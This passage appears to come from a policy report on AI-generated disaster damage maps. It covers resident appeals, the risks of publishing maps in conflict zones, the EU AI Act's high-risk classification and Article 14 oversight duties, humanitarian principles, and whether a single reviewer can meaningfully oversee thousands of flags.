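UNOSAT asks for ground feedback, which gives residents somewhere to write, but a proper appeal also requires a reply. Residents should be able to find their building by street or landmark and to object by phone or in person. The publisher can immediately mark the entry as contested so that nobody relies on it until it is reviewed. A reviewer who did not make the original judgement then looks at the resident's photographs or arranges a visit, and replies with reasons by a fixed date.

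An agency that refuses aid because of a map needs its own appeal process, so that a family can get a local office to look at their collapsed wall without first persuading a satellite centre in another country to change the map.

Appeals can't replace a random sample for measuring the map's errors. People have a strong reason to object if the map misses their ruined house, but may prefer to stay quiet if it flags their intact house as damaged. Appeals will therefore reveal missed damage more often than false alarms, and only where people know the map exists.

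### When publishing a map endangers people

In a war, the side that shelled a town can use a damage map to see which buildings still stand. A map of passable roads and working clinics shows where people are likely to gather. Mapping damage by small area instead of by building offers little protection, since a hexagon of the size HOT used in Venezuela might contain only one clinic.

The publisher can release district totals and give the detailed map only to responders who need it, or delay publication until people have moved. It has to decide before the first release, because withdrawing the map later won't remove copies people already have. Files from local contributors need the same care, because photographs with exact positions may identify who took them.

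Keeping a map secret also has drawbacks. Residents can't contest a map they have never seen, and a government may want to hide damage that its own forces caused. The decision whether to publish should therefore go to someone who knows the security situation and does not answer to either side in the conflict.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Two high-risk uses could apply to damage mapping. One is helping public authorities to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits and services. The other is dispatching emergency first response services or setting dispatch priorities (SpringLex, 2024).

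The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) uses two wildfire examples to illustrate which systems count as high-risk. It includes a system that predicts a fire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff, even though the system only supports their decisions, but excludes one that models how wildfires might spread with no link to dispatching anyone.

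By analogy, a damage map for general awareness would probably not be high-risk, but software that turned the same map into a ranked list of streets for rescue teams probably would be. Many maps fall somewhere between the two. Microsoft's lab, for example, describes its maps as aids to prioritisation, which could raise the question of whether they are high-risk if a European rescue service used them to dispatch teams. An authority that used flags to decide which families receive public assistance would have to consider the rule on benefits.

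According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, but high-risk systems must have it to comply.

The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in July 2026 moved the deadlines but left the core requirements unchanged, and the duties for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act would not normally cover a map that an American organisation makes for responders in Venezuela.

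Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

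### Humanitarian principles

The UN system's principles for the ethical use of AI, which its agency heads endorsed in 2022, call for people to be able to override a system and to decide whether to use it at all. They also require responsibility to rest with people or legal entities. The 1994 Red Cross and Red Crescent code of conduct for disaster relief predates damage models, but it commits relief agencies to being accountable to the people they try to help as well as to donors. An appeal process would be one way to meet that commitment.

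Researchers have questioned how well such commitments work. Gevaert and co-authors warned in *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management* (2021) that little was known about how hidden geographic biases affect disaster models, or how new developers and methods change who is accountable to whom. Later work, including the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's, has focused more on who has the power to refuse a system.

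### Whether a reviewer can really oversee the map

If a European rescue service using a ranked damage map asked one reviewer to approve its 8,000 flags within an hour, the reviewer would have 0.45 seconds for each flag.

| Requirement | This reviewer's position | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Has no error rates and sees no unflagged buildings | Error rates, a random sample and a list of unassessed areas |
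| Resist automation bias | Sees the model's answer first and has no time to look | Independent first judgements on a workload that people can finish |
| Interpret the output | Doesn't know whether 60% means probability or damaged area | A definition and training on local examples |
| Disregard or reverse it | Can only approve, or ask a manager who wants the map out | Authority to remove flags and reject the whole map |
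| Stop the system | Can't reach the person who publishes the map | A direct way to halt publication |

This reviewer would not provide the oversight that Article 14 describes, even if they signed off on every flag. Giving them a full week would solve only part of the problem, because they still could not reject the map.

The researchers who ran the damage model after Florida's 2024 hurricanes knew its test results, inspected every output, and withheld the Dekle Beach map when they judged it invalid. HOT's volunteers in Venezuela had less power. They could decline to confirm a flag but could not remove it. This limit is acceptable for people who only supply evidence, as long as someone else has the time and authority to act on it.

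To avoid an accountability sink, where no one can be held responsible for a decision, an organisation should name the person responsible for each decision before a disaster. One person is responsible for the published error rates and another for releasing and withdrawing the map. The official who uses the map to send a team or refuse a payment is responsible for that decision. The organisation can rehearse by sending the person in charge of release a map with misaligned outlines while a colleague phones to demand its immediate release. If that person releases the map anyway, the organisation needs to change the arrangement before a real disaster.
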